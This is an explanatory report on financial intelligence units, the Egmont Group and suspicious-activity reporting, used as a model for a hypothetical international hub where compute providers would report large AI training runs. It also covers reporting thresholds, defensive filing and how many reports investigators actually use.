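# Financial intelligence units and the Egmont Group as a model for an international AI reporting hub

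## What is a financial intelligence unit, and why consider one for AI?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is a national agency that receives reports from private firms about suspicious or large payments, analyses them, and passes the results to authorities that can act, usually the police or a prosecutor. The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), is part of the Treasury, and the British one, the UKFIU, is part of the National Crime Agency. FIUs also exchange information across borders, largely through a worldwide association called the Egmont Group. A few writers on AI governance have suggested copying this arrangement, with firms reporting large-scale use of computing power to national agencies, which would compare their reports through an international hub. No government or international body appears to run such a hub.

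FIUs exist because of money laundering, which means hiding the criminal origin of money. The standard account, as in the United Nations Development Programme's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy*, has three stages. Criminals bring the proceeds into the financial system, move them through transactions that obscure the trail, and then invest them as apparently clean money. A drug dealer might pay cash into a shop's account, send the money through companies in two countries, and then use it to buy a flat.

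Banks are well placed to notice this sort of thing but not to prove it. The law therefore requires banks and other firms that handle money, known as reporting entities, to file reports. Ravalomanda explains in *The role of FIUs in asset recovery* that a bank that notices an odd transaction but has no hard evidence of a crime goes to the FIU before anyone goes to the police, and the FIU decides whether the matter needs further action. The FIU can also use financial and administrative records that the bank never sees. According to the Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units*, the unit adds value through the analysis that this allows.

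The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026) describes an anonymised British case that covers most of the reporting chain. A business received a third-party payment of more than £60,000 that did not fit the services it sold. The reporting firm asked about the payment, but the answer did not explain the money's source or purpose. The firm also found payments linked to another business suspected of fraud, and a bare, generic website. It then filed a report asking the UKFIU for a "defence against money laundering", which would have protected the firm from prosecution if it let the money move. The UKFIU refused and sent the intelligence to a law enforcement agency, which suspected the director of being a money mule (someone who passes criminals' money through an account) and obtained an order freezing the funds. The agency's enquiries were still open when the booklet came out, so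 the case doesn't show whether anyone committed a crime. It is also a hand-picked success, since the booklet exists to show reporting firms what their work can achieve.

Countries differ in where they put the unit. The Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units* lists four models: a judicial FIU inside the judicial branch, a law enforcement FIU alongside existing police systems, an administrative FIU that acts as a buffer between the financial sector and investigators, and a hybrid of at least two of these. The global standard for FIUs, which the Caribbean regional body CFATF publishes as *Recommendation 29*, does not recommend one model over another, but it requires that the unit decide for itself what to analyse and what to pass on, free from political or industry interference, even when the unit is housed in a larger authority.

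### Suspicion and size

Firms file two kinds of reports with an FIU. They file a suspicious transaction report, which the UK and the US call a suspicious activity report (SAR), when something looks wrong. They file a threshold report when a transaction exceeds a fixed size, whether or not it seems odd. Under Recommendation 29, every FIU must receive at least suspicious transaction reports, but countries are asked only to consider whether a system for reporting large cash transactions would be feasible and useful.

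The United States has used threshold reports for half a century. According to the GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, banks, casinos and money services businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a single day. The report includes the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and details of the transaction. Such a rule is fairly easy to automate because it requires little judgement about guilt. Choosing the threshold is harder. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation; by 2023 the equivalent was about $72,880. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department was considering higher thresholds for both currency transaction reports and SARs, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). American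 SARs therefore also have a minimum amount, but they differ from currency transaction reports because the firm must also be suspicious.

People can evade a fixed threshold by splitting their deposits. Someone with $18,000 in cash, for example, can make two deposits of $9,000. American rules address this in two ways, according to the GAO. Since 1987, an institution has had to add together a day's cash transactions when it knows they are by or for the same person. A customer who seems to be splitting deposits on purpose is also a reason to file a SAR. But both measures depend on what a single institution knows. If the same person deposits $9,000 at each of two banks, neither bank has a total above $10,000 to report, and perhaps neither will notice anything strange.

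### The FATF and the Egmont Group

Two international bodies stand behind the national units, and people often confuse them.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the standards and assesses whether countries meet them. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and the Bank of Mongolia's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* reports 40 member countries and nine regional bodies. The FATF says over 200 jurisdictions have committed to its Recommendations. Assessors visit a country, compare its laws with the Recommendations, and judge how well its measures work in practice. They visited the United States in March 2026.

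The FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes what happens after a bad assessment. A country with 20 or more poor ratings for technical compliance enters a review, normally after a year to fix its problems. If it makes too little progress, the FATF draws up an action plan with it and can name it in one of the public statements that follow the FATF's plenary meetings in February, June and October. The FATF expects countries to act largely because they want to avoid being named and losing standing in the world economy. It takes no part in individual cases and has no power to investigate anyone or seize funds.

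The Egmont Group connects the FIUs. It began in 1995, when a few agencies, then known as "financial disclosure units", started looking for ways to cooperate, according to FinCEN's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units*. Its members are the FIUs, whose directors set the group's goals. In July 2026 it admitted the FIUs of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda, bringing the total to 186, according to the group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026). The group runs a secure channel for exchanging information, trains staff, and publishes descriptions of common laundering methods and warning signs. Like the FATF, it leaves financial investigations to each country's own authorities.

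An analyst at Rwanda's FIU who wants to know about an account in Warsaw can ask the Polish FIU over the Egmont channel. The FATF and its regional bodies assess whether Rwandan law gives her unit enough independence and access to records. Under FATF Recommendation 29, every FIU should apply for Egmont membership. A hub for AI reports would play Egmont's role. Either the hub or another body would still have to write common rules and check that countries followed them.

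### Computing power as something to report

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. In a training run, a computer uses a large body of data to adjust a model's internal numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers call each step a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOPs.

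The total follows from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% of their peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. These are round numbers chosen to illustrate the scale of what would be reported.

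Many developers rent some or all of their AI chips from compute providers, firms that sell access to chips, usually as a cloud service. To bill customers, a provider needs a record of which chips each customer had and for how long. The main practical reason to think compute is reportable is that providers already have these raw figures in their accounts, much as banks already record the size of deposits.

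Computing power is also easier to track because it depends on physical equipment. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas large-scale AI work often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues conclude that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems right about measurement and reporting if the provider cooperates, but it looks optimistic about verification if the reader of a report distrusts the firm that wrote it or the country the firm is in.

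A cloud bill also leaves out important information. In the example above, the number of chips and hours gives a ceiling of about 8 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure depends on how intensively the customer used the chips. Chip-hours also don't show whether the customer was training a new model or serving an old one to the public. And a developer that trains in its own data centre gets no cloud bill, so a reporting duty that applied only to compute providers would not cover it. Sastry and colleagues therefore list required reporting by cloud providers and AI developers together, as one policy idea among several, though they disagree among themselves about which of the ideas are desirable. Some AI laws already require certain reports from such firms.

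Size is an imperfect sign of risk. Sastry and colleagues argue that more compute predictably improves general performance, which is why a very large training run is worth knowing about. They also warn that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and that better algorithms and hardware can weaken controls based on compute. A suspicious transaction report points to a possible crime, but training a large model is ordinarily lawful. Most compute reports would therefore resemble the $10,000 cash report, which records a large transaction without alleging wrongdoing.

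### The problem a hub would address

A bank can see its customers' activity only in its own accounts. The FATF's *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) says that a single institution sees one small piece of a large puzzle, and that criminals exploit this limited view by using several institutions, within one country or across borders.

Within one country, the FIU narrows that gap because everyone reports to it. In a case from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025), one firm reported an account that was receiving large sums from several countries and sending them abroad again. A different firm then reported a customer who at first seemed unrelated. The two shared a UK address and a method of moving money, and the authorities eventually took more than £28,000 from their accounts. Neither firm could have found the connection from its own records. When the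 second account is in another country, the national FIU can't see it either, and needs the Egmont channel to ask that country's FIU.

The argument for an AI hub applies the same reasoning to compute. A provider knows its own customers, and a government can require firms under its jurisdiction to report but has much less power over firms elsewhere. An AI project can rent from several providers in several countries, perhaps through subsidiaries with different names. Suppose that two countries each required compute providers to report any customer who used more than 5 × 10^25 operations in a year, and that a developer used 3 × 10^25 with a provider in each. The developer's total of 6 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold, but neither provider would have to report it.

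A hub would not fix that by itself, because it can only compare reports that somebody has filed. The countries would first have to lower the threshold, say to 10^25 operations, and accept many more reports about ordinary customers. Each country's AI reporting unit (the hypothetical equivalent of an FIU) would then hold one report of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the two reports would name different companies. The hub's task would be to let the units discover that both companies have the same owner.

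How far this problem applies to AI depends on how easily a project can be divided. Money can be split at almost no cost, but a single training run is harder to divide because its chips must keep exchanging results. Sastry and colleagues note that developers typically concentrate the chips in large data centres to limit this communication overhead. But a project also includes early experiments, later rounds of training and the daily running of the finished model, which can all happen in different places with different providers. A hub would probably be more useful for projects spread out in this way than for one very large run in a single building, which the host country's own reporting rules could cover.

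## How does a private report become intelligence?

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Booklet March 2026* (2026) describes two groups that stole more than £300,000 through transfers that looked like legitimate charity spending. A reporting firm asked the UK Financial Intelligence Unit for a defence against money laundering. The unit refused, and a law enforcement agency then obtained orders freezing more than £10,000. Investigators later found that one suspect had gambled over £1 million. Members of the groups were convicted and sentenced to prison. The freezing orders seem to have covered only a small part of the stolen money, so the report probably mattered more because it led investigators to the people involved.

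The route from a firm's report to a police investigation is broadly similar across countries because the FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 29 describes an FIU's work. The Egmont Group (2025) reprints the note in its charter and treats it as binding on every member. Under the note, an FIU receives reports, requests more information when needed, analyses what it has, and passes on selected results.

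### From receipt to dissemination

According to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025*, member FIUs received 22.6 million suspicion-based reports in 2024, along with 852 million threshold reports and 305 million reports of cash transactions. Analysts can't read that many reports closely. Under the interpretive note, a unit should consider everything it receives, but it may analyse either single reports or a selection, depending on their type and number and on how the recipients will use the results. An AI reporting unit would probably receive far fewer reports at first, because so few customers run jobs of 10^25 operations. Its analysts could read every report, but they would have little ordinary activity to compare it with.

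A first report usually leaves a lot out. In the charity case, an analyst would want to know who controlled the accounts that received the money, when those people opened them, and where the money went next. Under the note, an FIU should be able to ask the reporting firm for such details, including the customer and transaction records that FATF rules require firms to keep. It should also have access to the widest possible range of financial, administrative and police information, as well as public sources and, where appropriate, commercial data.

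Operational analysis uses this material to study particular people and sums of money. It tries to establish who took part, where the funds went, and how the suspects connect to a possible crime. Plenitude Consulting's *UKFIU Publishes June 2026 SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026) summarises several British cases in which SARs helped investigators connect accounts, businesses, devices and people across separate investigations. For example, if the same phone logs in to a charity's account and to an account in somebody else's fraud report, an analyst has a reason to read the two reports together. Software is good at finding such overlaps, and the interpretive note encourages units to use it, but not as a full replacement for human judgement. An analyst still has to consider whether the phone might belong to a fraudster or to someone with a legitimate reason to use both accounts, such as a bookkeeper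 with two clients.

Strategic analysis looks for trends across many reports and needn't identify anyone. In Jersey, a small island finance centre, for example, the most common grounds that firms gave for reporting in 2025 were fraud or false accounting (26.2%) and account activity that didn't match what the firm knew about the customer (18.6%), according to Comsure's *Its out the JFIU 2025 Qtr 4 report has been published*. In the last quarter, firms placed the underlying crime in the UK in 37.9% of reports. The Jersey unit also published a scenario about laundering through cryptocurrency for firms that set up trusts and companies.

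Findings like these can help a supervisor decide which firms to inspect or a bank decide what to watch for. But they describe what firms noticed and chose to report rather than what criminals did. Jersey had nearly twice as many reports about politically exposed persons (people whose prominent public roles put them at higher risk of bribery) in that quarter as in the others. The difference could reflect more corruption or one bank reviewing its old files.

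The FIU then decides what to pass on. When it finds grounds for suspicion, it can send its results to the police or another authority without a request. Under the note, it should be selective so that recipients can concentrate on relevant cases. An authority can also ask for information, but the FIU still decides whether to analyse the matter and whether to answer.

In 2025 the Jersey unit received 2,160 suspicious activity reports (SARs) and more than 3,600 other reports, and sent out 1,121 intelligence reports within Jersey and 780 abroad, according to Comsure's *Key Takeaways from FIU Jersey's 2025 Annual Report* (2026). These figures show that a small unit can produce many intelligence reports relative to what it receives. They don't give a success rate, because one intelligence report can draw on several SARs and one SAR can contribute to several intelligence reports.

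The UK has some 400 times as many SARs and relies more on investigators searching the reports themselves. The National Crime Agency says law enforcement users have been switching to a shared system, the SARs Digital Service. The UKFIU still picks out some reports by hand. According to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, it sent 1,101 SARs about terrorist financing to counter-terrorism police in 2024–25. That was roughly one in every 790 SARs it received.

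What the police receive is intelligence, which is weaker than evidence. It gives them a reason to look at an account. To prove a case in court, British investigators normally go back to the bank with a court order and obtain the underlying records, which also helps to keep the original report out of the trial. Twice a year the UKFIU asks investigators how they used SARs, and it prints some of their answers in booklets for the firms that filed them. Without this, a firm might file for years and never learn whether anyone read its work. (How many of the reports are useful is a separate and harder question.)

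### The law around a report

Firms wouldn't report reliably without a legal duty to do so and legal protection when they do. FATF Recommendation 20 calls on countries to make financial institutions report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorist financing. Because "reasonable grounds" are enough, a bank can't escape the duty by deliberately ignoring warning signs. In the UK, a person in a regulated firm who fails to report can go to prison.

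Regulators also pursue firms whose systems may have been too weak to detect much. Clare and Clifford (2026) report in *POCA Advisory Issue 3* that in September 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, announced a criminal investigation into whether the payment company Euro Exchange Securities UK failed to set up adequate controls against money laundering. The company had processed more than £2 billion in the preceding 12 months. The investigation appears to be the authority's first major public one of this kind since NatWest's conviction in 2021, so banks' fear of prosecution is based on rather few cases.

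Banks owe their customers confidentiality, so a customer whose bank wrongly reported him might sue. Under FATF Recommendation 21, the law should protect firms and their staff from criminal and civil liability if they report a suspicion in good faith, even if they didn't know what the crime was and even if no crime took place. A compute provider would need similar protection, since its contracts may promise to keep customers' activities secret. The Egmont Group's charter has a separate protection for the FIU's own employees. Its stated reason is that people could otherwise use lawsuits to obstruct the unit.

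The same FATF recommendation bans firms from telling the customer about a report, which lawyers call "tipping off". A suspect who hears about a report can empty the account, destroy records or leave the country. The ban is awkward for staff when a customer asks why a payment has stalled, because they can't give the real reason. Prosecutions are uncommon, and Clare and Clifford call *R v Osmond*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2026, a rare example. This could be because staff mostly obey the rule, or because investigators seldom find out when someone warns a valued customer.

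FIUs must also keep reports confidential. The interpretive note requires a unit to have rules on who may see, store and pass on information, give its staff suitable security clearances, and limit access to its buildings and computer systems. Under the charter, even the unit's parent agency should not be able to look through its files. Breaches still happen; Plenitude Consulting's *UKFIU publishes Annual SARs Report for 2023* (2025) mentions eight involving SARs in 2023–24.

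The best-known breach took place in the United States. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series of stories based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. The reports covered more than $2 trillion in transactions, mostly from 2011 to 2017. Banks had flagged these transactions, but nobody showed that all of them were criminal. A former FinCEN adviser, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose the reports, and in 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

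A leaked SAR names a customer whom a bank suspected but whom prosecutors may never have charged. It also identifies the firm that reported, and sometimes its staff, and sets out the bank's reasoning, from which a careful launderer could learn what to avoid. Before journalists published leaked SARs, FinCEN warned that disclosure could harm investigations and endanger those who file. The journalists had a serious argument for publishing them, which was that large banks had kept moving money for customers they themselves had reported, and the public had no other way to find out.

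Edwards was an insider with legitimate access. Locked rooms and security clearances do little to stop such a person, though logging every search and restricting staff to their own cases might limit how much an insider can take. This seems a strong reason for an international AI hub not to keep its own copy of every country's reports. If the reports stay in national units and the hub only helps to compare them, one leaker can expose only one country's reports.

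### Stopping a payment before it happens

Most SARs describe money that has already moved, but a British firm can request a defence against money laundering (DAML) before it acts. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that transfers money it suspects to be criminal may itself commit a money laundering offence. It can avoid this by describing its suspicion and the planned transaction to the UKFIU and waiting for an answer.

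When a firm asks to go ahead with a transaction it suspects, the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) has seven working days to reply. If it agrees, or doesn't reply in time, the firm may go ahead and has a defence if the money turns out to be criminal. If it refuses, the firm must wait up to 31 more days, which a court can extend, while investigators decide whether to apply for a freezing order. Agreement protects the firm but doesn't mean that the money is clean, and the police may still investigate the customer.

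A bank may also need to request a DAML before closing an account, because it would have to return the balance. AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet showcasing latest ML case studies* summarises a case in which a firm requested one to end its relationship with a customer. The UKFIU refused and referred the matter to law enforcement, and investigators then uncovered a larger fraud network. If the firm had closed the account and returned the money without asking, the customer could have moved it to another bank.

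The UKFIU received 866,616 SARs in 2024–25, about 2,400 a day. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports 57,666 DAML requests, which are requests for permission to act. That was up 1% on the year before and equal to about one for every fifteen SARs. Decisions took 2.8 days on average, down from 3.11, according to AAT Comment, the accounting technicians' magazine.

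Different kinds of firms use these requests very differently. The following figures from the National Crime Agency cover reports submitted through its newer online portal, which received 98% of all SARs that year.

| Reporting firm | SARs | DAML requests | Requests per 100 SARs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5 |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 14,153 | 107 | 1 |
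| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 59 |
| Estate and letting agents | 890 | 454 | 51 |
| Dealers in high-value goods | 336 | 265 | 79 |

Timing probably explains this. Solicitors and car dealers tend to become suspicious while a deal is still pending. Banks handle millions of payments that take seconds, and their monitoring often flags an unusual one only after it has gone through.

The requests led the authorities to deny suspected criminals £382.6 million in 2024–25, a record high according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). "Denied" covers money that the authorities froze or otherwise restrained, and a court may later release some of it. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* attributes the total to tens of thousands of requests from firms and greater capacity in law enforcement agencies.

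Earlier totals were lower. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* gives £272.6 million for 2022–23 and £240.1 million for 2023–24. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* gives £818.45 million for those two years and the one before combined, which implies roughly £306 million in 2021–22. The total fell for two years and then jumped by about 59% in 2024–25, when the number of requests rose by only 1%, so the amount denied must depend on much more than the number of requests. A less prominent figure in the same agency report may be more encouraging. In 2023–24, refusals rose by 61% in cases with no earlier police investigation, where the firm had told the authorities about something they weren't already pursuing.

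The National Crime Agency's *Publications* page now lists a SARs Annual Report 2026, so the 2024–25 counts are no longer the newest. The agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* reports that the value of assets it denied to criminals in 2025–26 was 198% higher than its average for the previous three years. That figure covers all of the agency's work on criminal assets, and DAML requests are only one part of that work.

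A compute provider with doubts about a customer could similarly ask an AI reporting unit before starting a large job, and a three-day wait would matter little to a three-month training run. The legal basis would be harder to copy. A British bank asks for a defence because moving the money could make it guilty of a crime. Renting out chips for a large training run is ordinarily lawful, so the provider would need no defence unless a legislature first created an offence or required a licence.

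### Types of unit and their powers

Most countries have chosen an administrative FIU. Of the 139 units that answered the Egmont Group's 2025 survey, 102 were administrative, 18 were law enforcement units, two were judicial, and 17 were hybrids.

Banks may find it easier to report to an administrative unit such as FinCEN, which doesn't arrest people and passes to the police only what it thinks is worth sending. Using an administrative unit causes some delay, because it has to persuade another agency to act. A law enforcement unit such as the UKFIU can move quickly because it is close to investigators and their records, but a bank may worry that a vague suspicion will immediately become a police matter.

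A judicial unit may be well protected from interference by ministers and able to get court orders quickly, but it can have trouble exchanging information with foreign units outside a court system. Hybrid units try to combine the advantages of different models. Of the 17 hybrids, eight mix the administrative and law enforcement models, seven mix judicial and law enforcement, and two mix administrative and judicial.

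A unit's powers are harder to infer from its label than one might expect. In the same survey, 97 units could postpone or suspend transactions, 58 could freeze funds or other assets, and 18 could seize them. Only 22 carried out criminal investigations or prosecutions. Since only 37 units were not purely administrative, at least 60 purely administrative units could postpone or suspend transactions. Countries evidently think that a unit should be able to hold a suspicious transfer temporarily, even if other authorities handle everything afterwards.

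Seventy units also regulated and supervised the firms that report to them. Such a unit can see which banks file suspiciously few reports and then inspect them. But firms could also be more guarded with a unit that might later punish them. A compliance officer may file a report to protect the bank and leave out anything that reflects badly on it. A country designing an AI reporting unit would face the same choice, and the survey's near-even split suggests that there is no consensus in finance.

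### Operational independence

A financial intelligence unit can see people's bank records and pass them to the police, so a government could use it to harass opponents, and a minister could use it to stop an investigation. The FATF guards against both by requiring the unit to make its own decisions, a rule known as operational independence.

In 2025 the Egmont Group turned this principle into 18 detailed requirements. The heads of the FIUs approved them in Luxembourg in July and endorsed them in November, and the group's charter makes them as binding as the definition of an FIU. Four are marked as derived from the FATF's existing criteria. Many of the others address less obvious ways of controlling a formally independent unit.

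A financial intelligence unit must be able to set its own priorities, close its own cases, decide which requests to answer, and obtain information without relying on a third party. It must also be able to sign agreements with foreign units and domestic agencies. If it sits inside a larger authority, it needs its own servers and its own premises, which only its staff and managers can enter. These requirements are demanding for a unit inside a police agency, since it is put there largely to be close to the police.

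The head of a financial intelligence unit should be appointed promptly, on merit and without political influence, and dismissed only for documented poor performance or breach of duty. The head should define senior jobs, hire the staff, and have the final say on transferring them, so that a ministry can't quietly move an analyst who is working on an inconvenient case. Staff should not have to do work outside the unit's mandate.

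A unit also needs enough money and should control how it spends it. It should be able to decide when its staff travel, within its budget, because a government that refused to let analysts attend meetings abroad could cut the unit off from its foreign counterparts without changing its legal powers.

An agency with this much freedom could abuse the information it holds, and the requirements partly address this risk. The unit must account for its actions, for example through annual reports to parliament. It must also be open about its funding and governance, and hold its staff to a code of conduct. It is unclear how much this achieves, because the unit must keep its most sensitive decisions secret. Parliament usually can't check whether the unit ignored a report about a minister's relative, for example, even if it can see how many reports the unit sent to the police.

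Independence would probably matter at least as much for compute reports. If the receiving unit belonged to a ministry that mainly promoted the country's own AI companies, foreign developers would have good reason to fear that their reports would reach competitors. Separate servers and job security for the unit's head would give other countries specific safeguards to check, though they wouldn't remove that fear.

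The last requirement is that any evaluation of a unit should consider how it works in practice as well as its formal structure. Until 30 November 2028, the Egmont Group will not review or sanction existing members over the revised provisions, as long as they can show that they are making an effort to adapt. A unit with a substantiated difficulty can ask for more time.

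## How many of the reports are useful?

Financial intelligence units count the reports they receive, but few authorities record what happens to each one afterwards. The worldwide totals for 2024, 22.6 million suspicion-based reports and 852 million threshold reports, are probably too low because only 139 of the Egmont Group's 182 members answered its 2025 request for data. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million cash reports for the United States alone. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) gives about 2.3 million SARs for 2019, so the US number has roughly doubled in six years.

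There may be more crime to report, or banks may have become better at spotting it. They may also be reporting on weaker suspicions than before, which would make each report less informative.

### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) gave the first formal account of how fines could cause this. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

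The model has one bank, one government and one transfer of money. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which may produce a warning. Warnings are right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then chooses whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, not the warning, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

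Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering, and δ the probability that monitoring gives the right answer. Then:

chance of laundering after a warning = αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]

chance of laundering without a warning = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that monitoring is right 90% of the time. (Real laundering is surely much rarer, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank gets warnings about 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the innocent ones, so half of the warnings are correct. Of the 820 transfers that trigger no warning, 10 are laundering, or one in 82.

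The government gains from each successful prosecution, but its costs rise with the square of its effort, so it investigates harder when laundering is more likely. Suppose its costs and gains lead it to choose a level of effort that makes its chance of uncovering the truth equal to the chance of laundering. If the bank reports only when it has a warning, the government has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer and a one in 82 chance for an unreported one.

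Now consider a transfer without a warning. Reporting it costs the bank, say, $100 in staff time. If the bank stays silent, it risks a fine, but only if the transfer is laundering and the government finds out. It will stay silent as long as

fine × 1/82 × 1/82 ≤ $100

which means a fine of up to $672,400. Above that, the bank does better to report every transfer, including those it has no reason to suspect. There is also a minimum, because a bank that faces only a small fine won't pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the fine has to be at least about $25,500.

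| Per 1,000 transfers | Bank reports only warnings | Bank reports everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Reports about actual laundering | 90 | 100 |
| Chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer | 50% | 10% |
| Laundering cases prosecuted | 45 | 10 |

The bank in the right-hand column has reported every launderer, but the government prosecutes far fewer of them because it no longer knows where to look. The government would do exactly as well with no reports. The average chance of uncovering the truth is 10% in both columns, though the model makes concentrated effort more expensive, so the 45 prosecutions in the left-hand column also cost the government more.

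Takáts's general result is that prosecutions first rise with the fine and then fall back to where they started. He calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls once tax rates get too high. It follows that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates unreported transfers harder, which already makes it riskier for the bank not to report. If the harm rose by half in the example, the highest useful fine would fall from $672,400 to about $448,000.

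### Lower fines and a fee per report

The obvious remedy is to lower the fines. Takáts also suggests a "safe harbor", in which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period.

He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report. Each extra report makes the others less informative, and a fee makes the bank take that into account. Sometimes no fine can work without a fee. If monitoring cost $1,000 per transfer in the example, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. A $50 fee, on top of the $100 in staff time, would be enough to create a range of fines that worked. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour rather than raise revenue.

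A regulator would struggle to set the right fine in practice because it can't observe how accurate a bank's warnings are. Takáts advises setting fines too low rather than too high, since in the model excessive fines leave society worse off than no fines. But that conclusion depends on reports becoming completely uninformative, which happens in the model because each report is just a yes or a no. A real SAR includes names, account details and a written explanation of the suspicion, so an analyst can often tell a weak report from a strong one. Too many reports would then waste analysts' time without making the good reports worthless.

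A fee might also discourage a bank from sending a doubtful report that would have exposed a serious crime. The fee could be harder on small banks, even if the industry as a whole got the money back. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and found that complying with the reporting law cost each of the three smallest about 2% of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1%.

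### Have banks been crying wolf?

Takáts tested the theory against American figures from around 2001. The number of SARs filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines were also rising, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks seemed to be filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they had found anything suspicious, a practice known as defensive filing.

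This evidence fits the model, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, prosecutors may have had different priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The prosecution figures also cover only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases in which SARs helped to convict someone of a more serious crime.

In a stronger study from Italy, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. They used confidential data on inspections and report quality. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

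This weakens the case for treating rising numbers as proof of defensive filing. It is still compatible with Takáts, because his curve rises before it falls and Italian banks may have been on the rising part. American banks face heavier pressure than they did when he wrote. FinCEN's fines for failures to file SARs were $35 million in 2004, while its civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion, from only three firms. It is hard to say whether that pressure has pushed banks past the peak without knowing how many of their reports anyone uses.

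### The share of reports that investigators use

In the best-known European estimate, authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. Europol, the EU's police agency, published the figure in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) and reported that it hadn't changed since 2006. The figure is rough because countries differ in what they count as a report and as an investigation.

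American surveys seem much more encouraging. In its 2020 study, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% replied. It estimated that 72% of those who carried out investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports (mainly SARs and cash reports), as had 44% of those working on prosecutions.

But these are percentages of people, while Europol's is a percentage of reports. If 10,000 investigators each used ten SARs a year, all of them would count as users, but they would have used only about 2% of the 4.8 million filed. In FinCEN's own survey, which has the same limitation, about 91% of the roughly 1,400 users who replied found the data valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

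Other figures measure the share of investigations that involve a report. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, is an unusually heavy user of the reports. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of its new investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, and 88.6% had at least one such report about the main suspect. The 11.7% figure probably understates the reports' value, since a report can also help an investigation that started some other way. The 88.6% figure probably overstates it, because about two-thirds of the investigations had a cash report about the main suspect, which may show only that the person runs a business that takes a lot of cash.

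FinCEN's figures imply that cash reports started about 1% of IRS investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the reporting rules, puts the share at 9.2%, but that is cash reports' share of the investigations that began with any kind of report.

The FBI's figures show that some reports are valuable to investigators even though most aren't. In its programme against organised drug crime, 47.6% of active investigations had links to SARs or cash reports. But across the five programmes FinCEN lists, the FBI's suspects appeared in only about 20,000 SARs, equivalent to 0.4% of the SARs filed that year. Many other agencies use the database, so the full share must be higher, but it would take a lot of them to bring it near half.

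GAO's 2024 study measured the use of cash reports more directly, from computer records of which reports law enforcement agencies had opened. Firms filed more than 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Yet GAO estimated from its survey for the same study that 96% of agencies had used cash reports.

The records are an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or find what she needs on the search screen without opening a report. Some large agencies also keep copies on their own systems. When GAO included those systems in its count for 2023, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports during that year. No comparable count seems to exist for SARs, which should be accessed at a higher rate because each starts from a suspicion.

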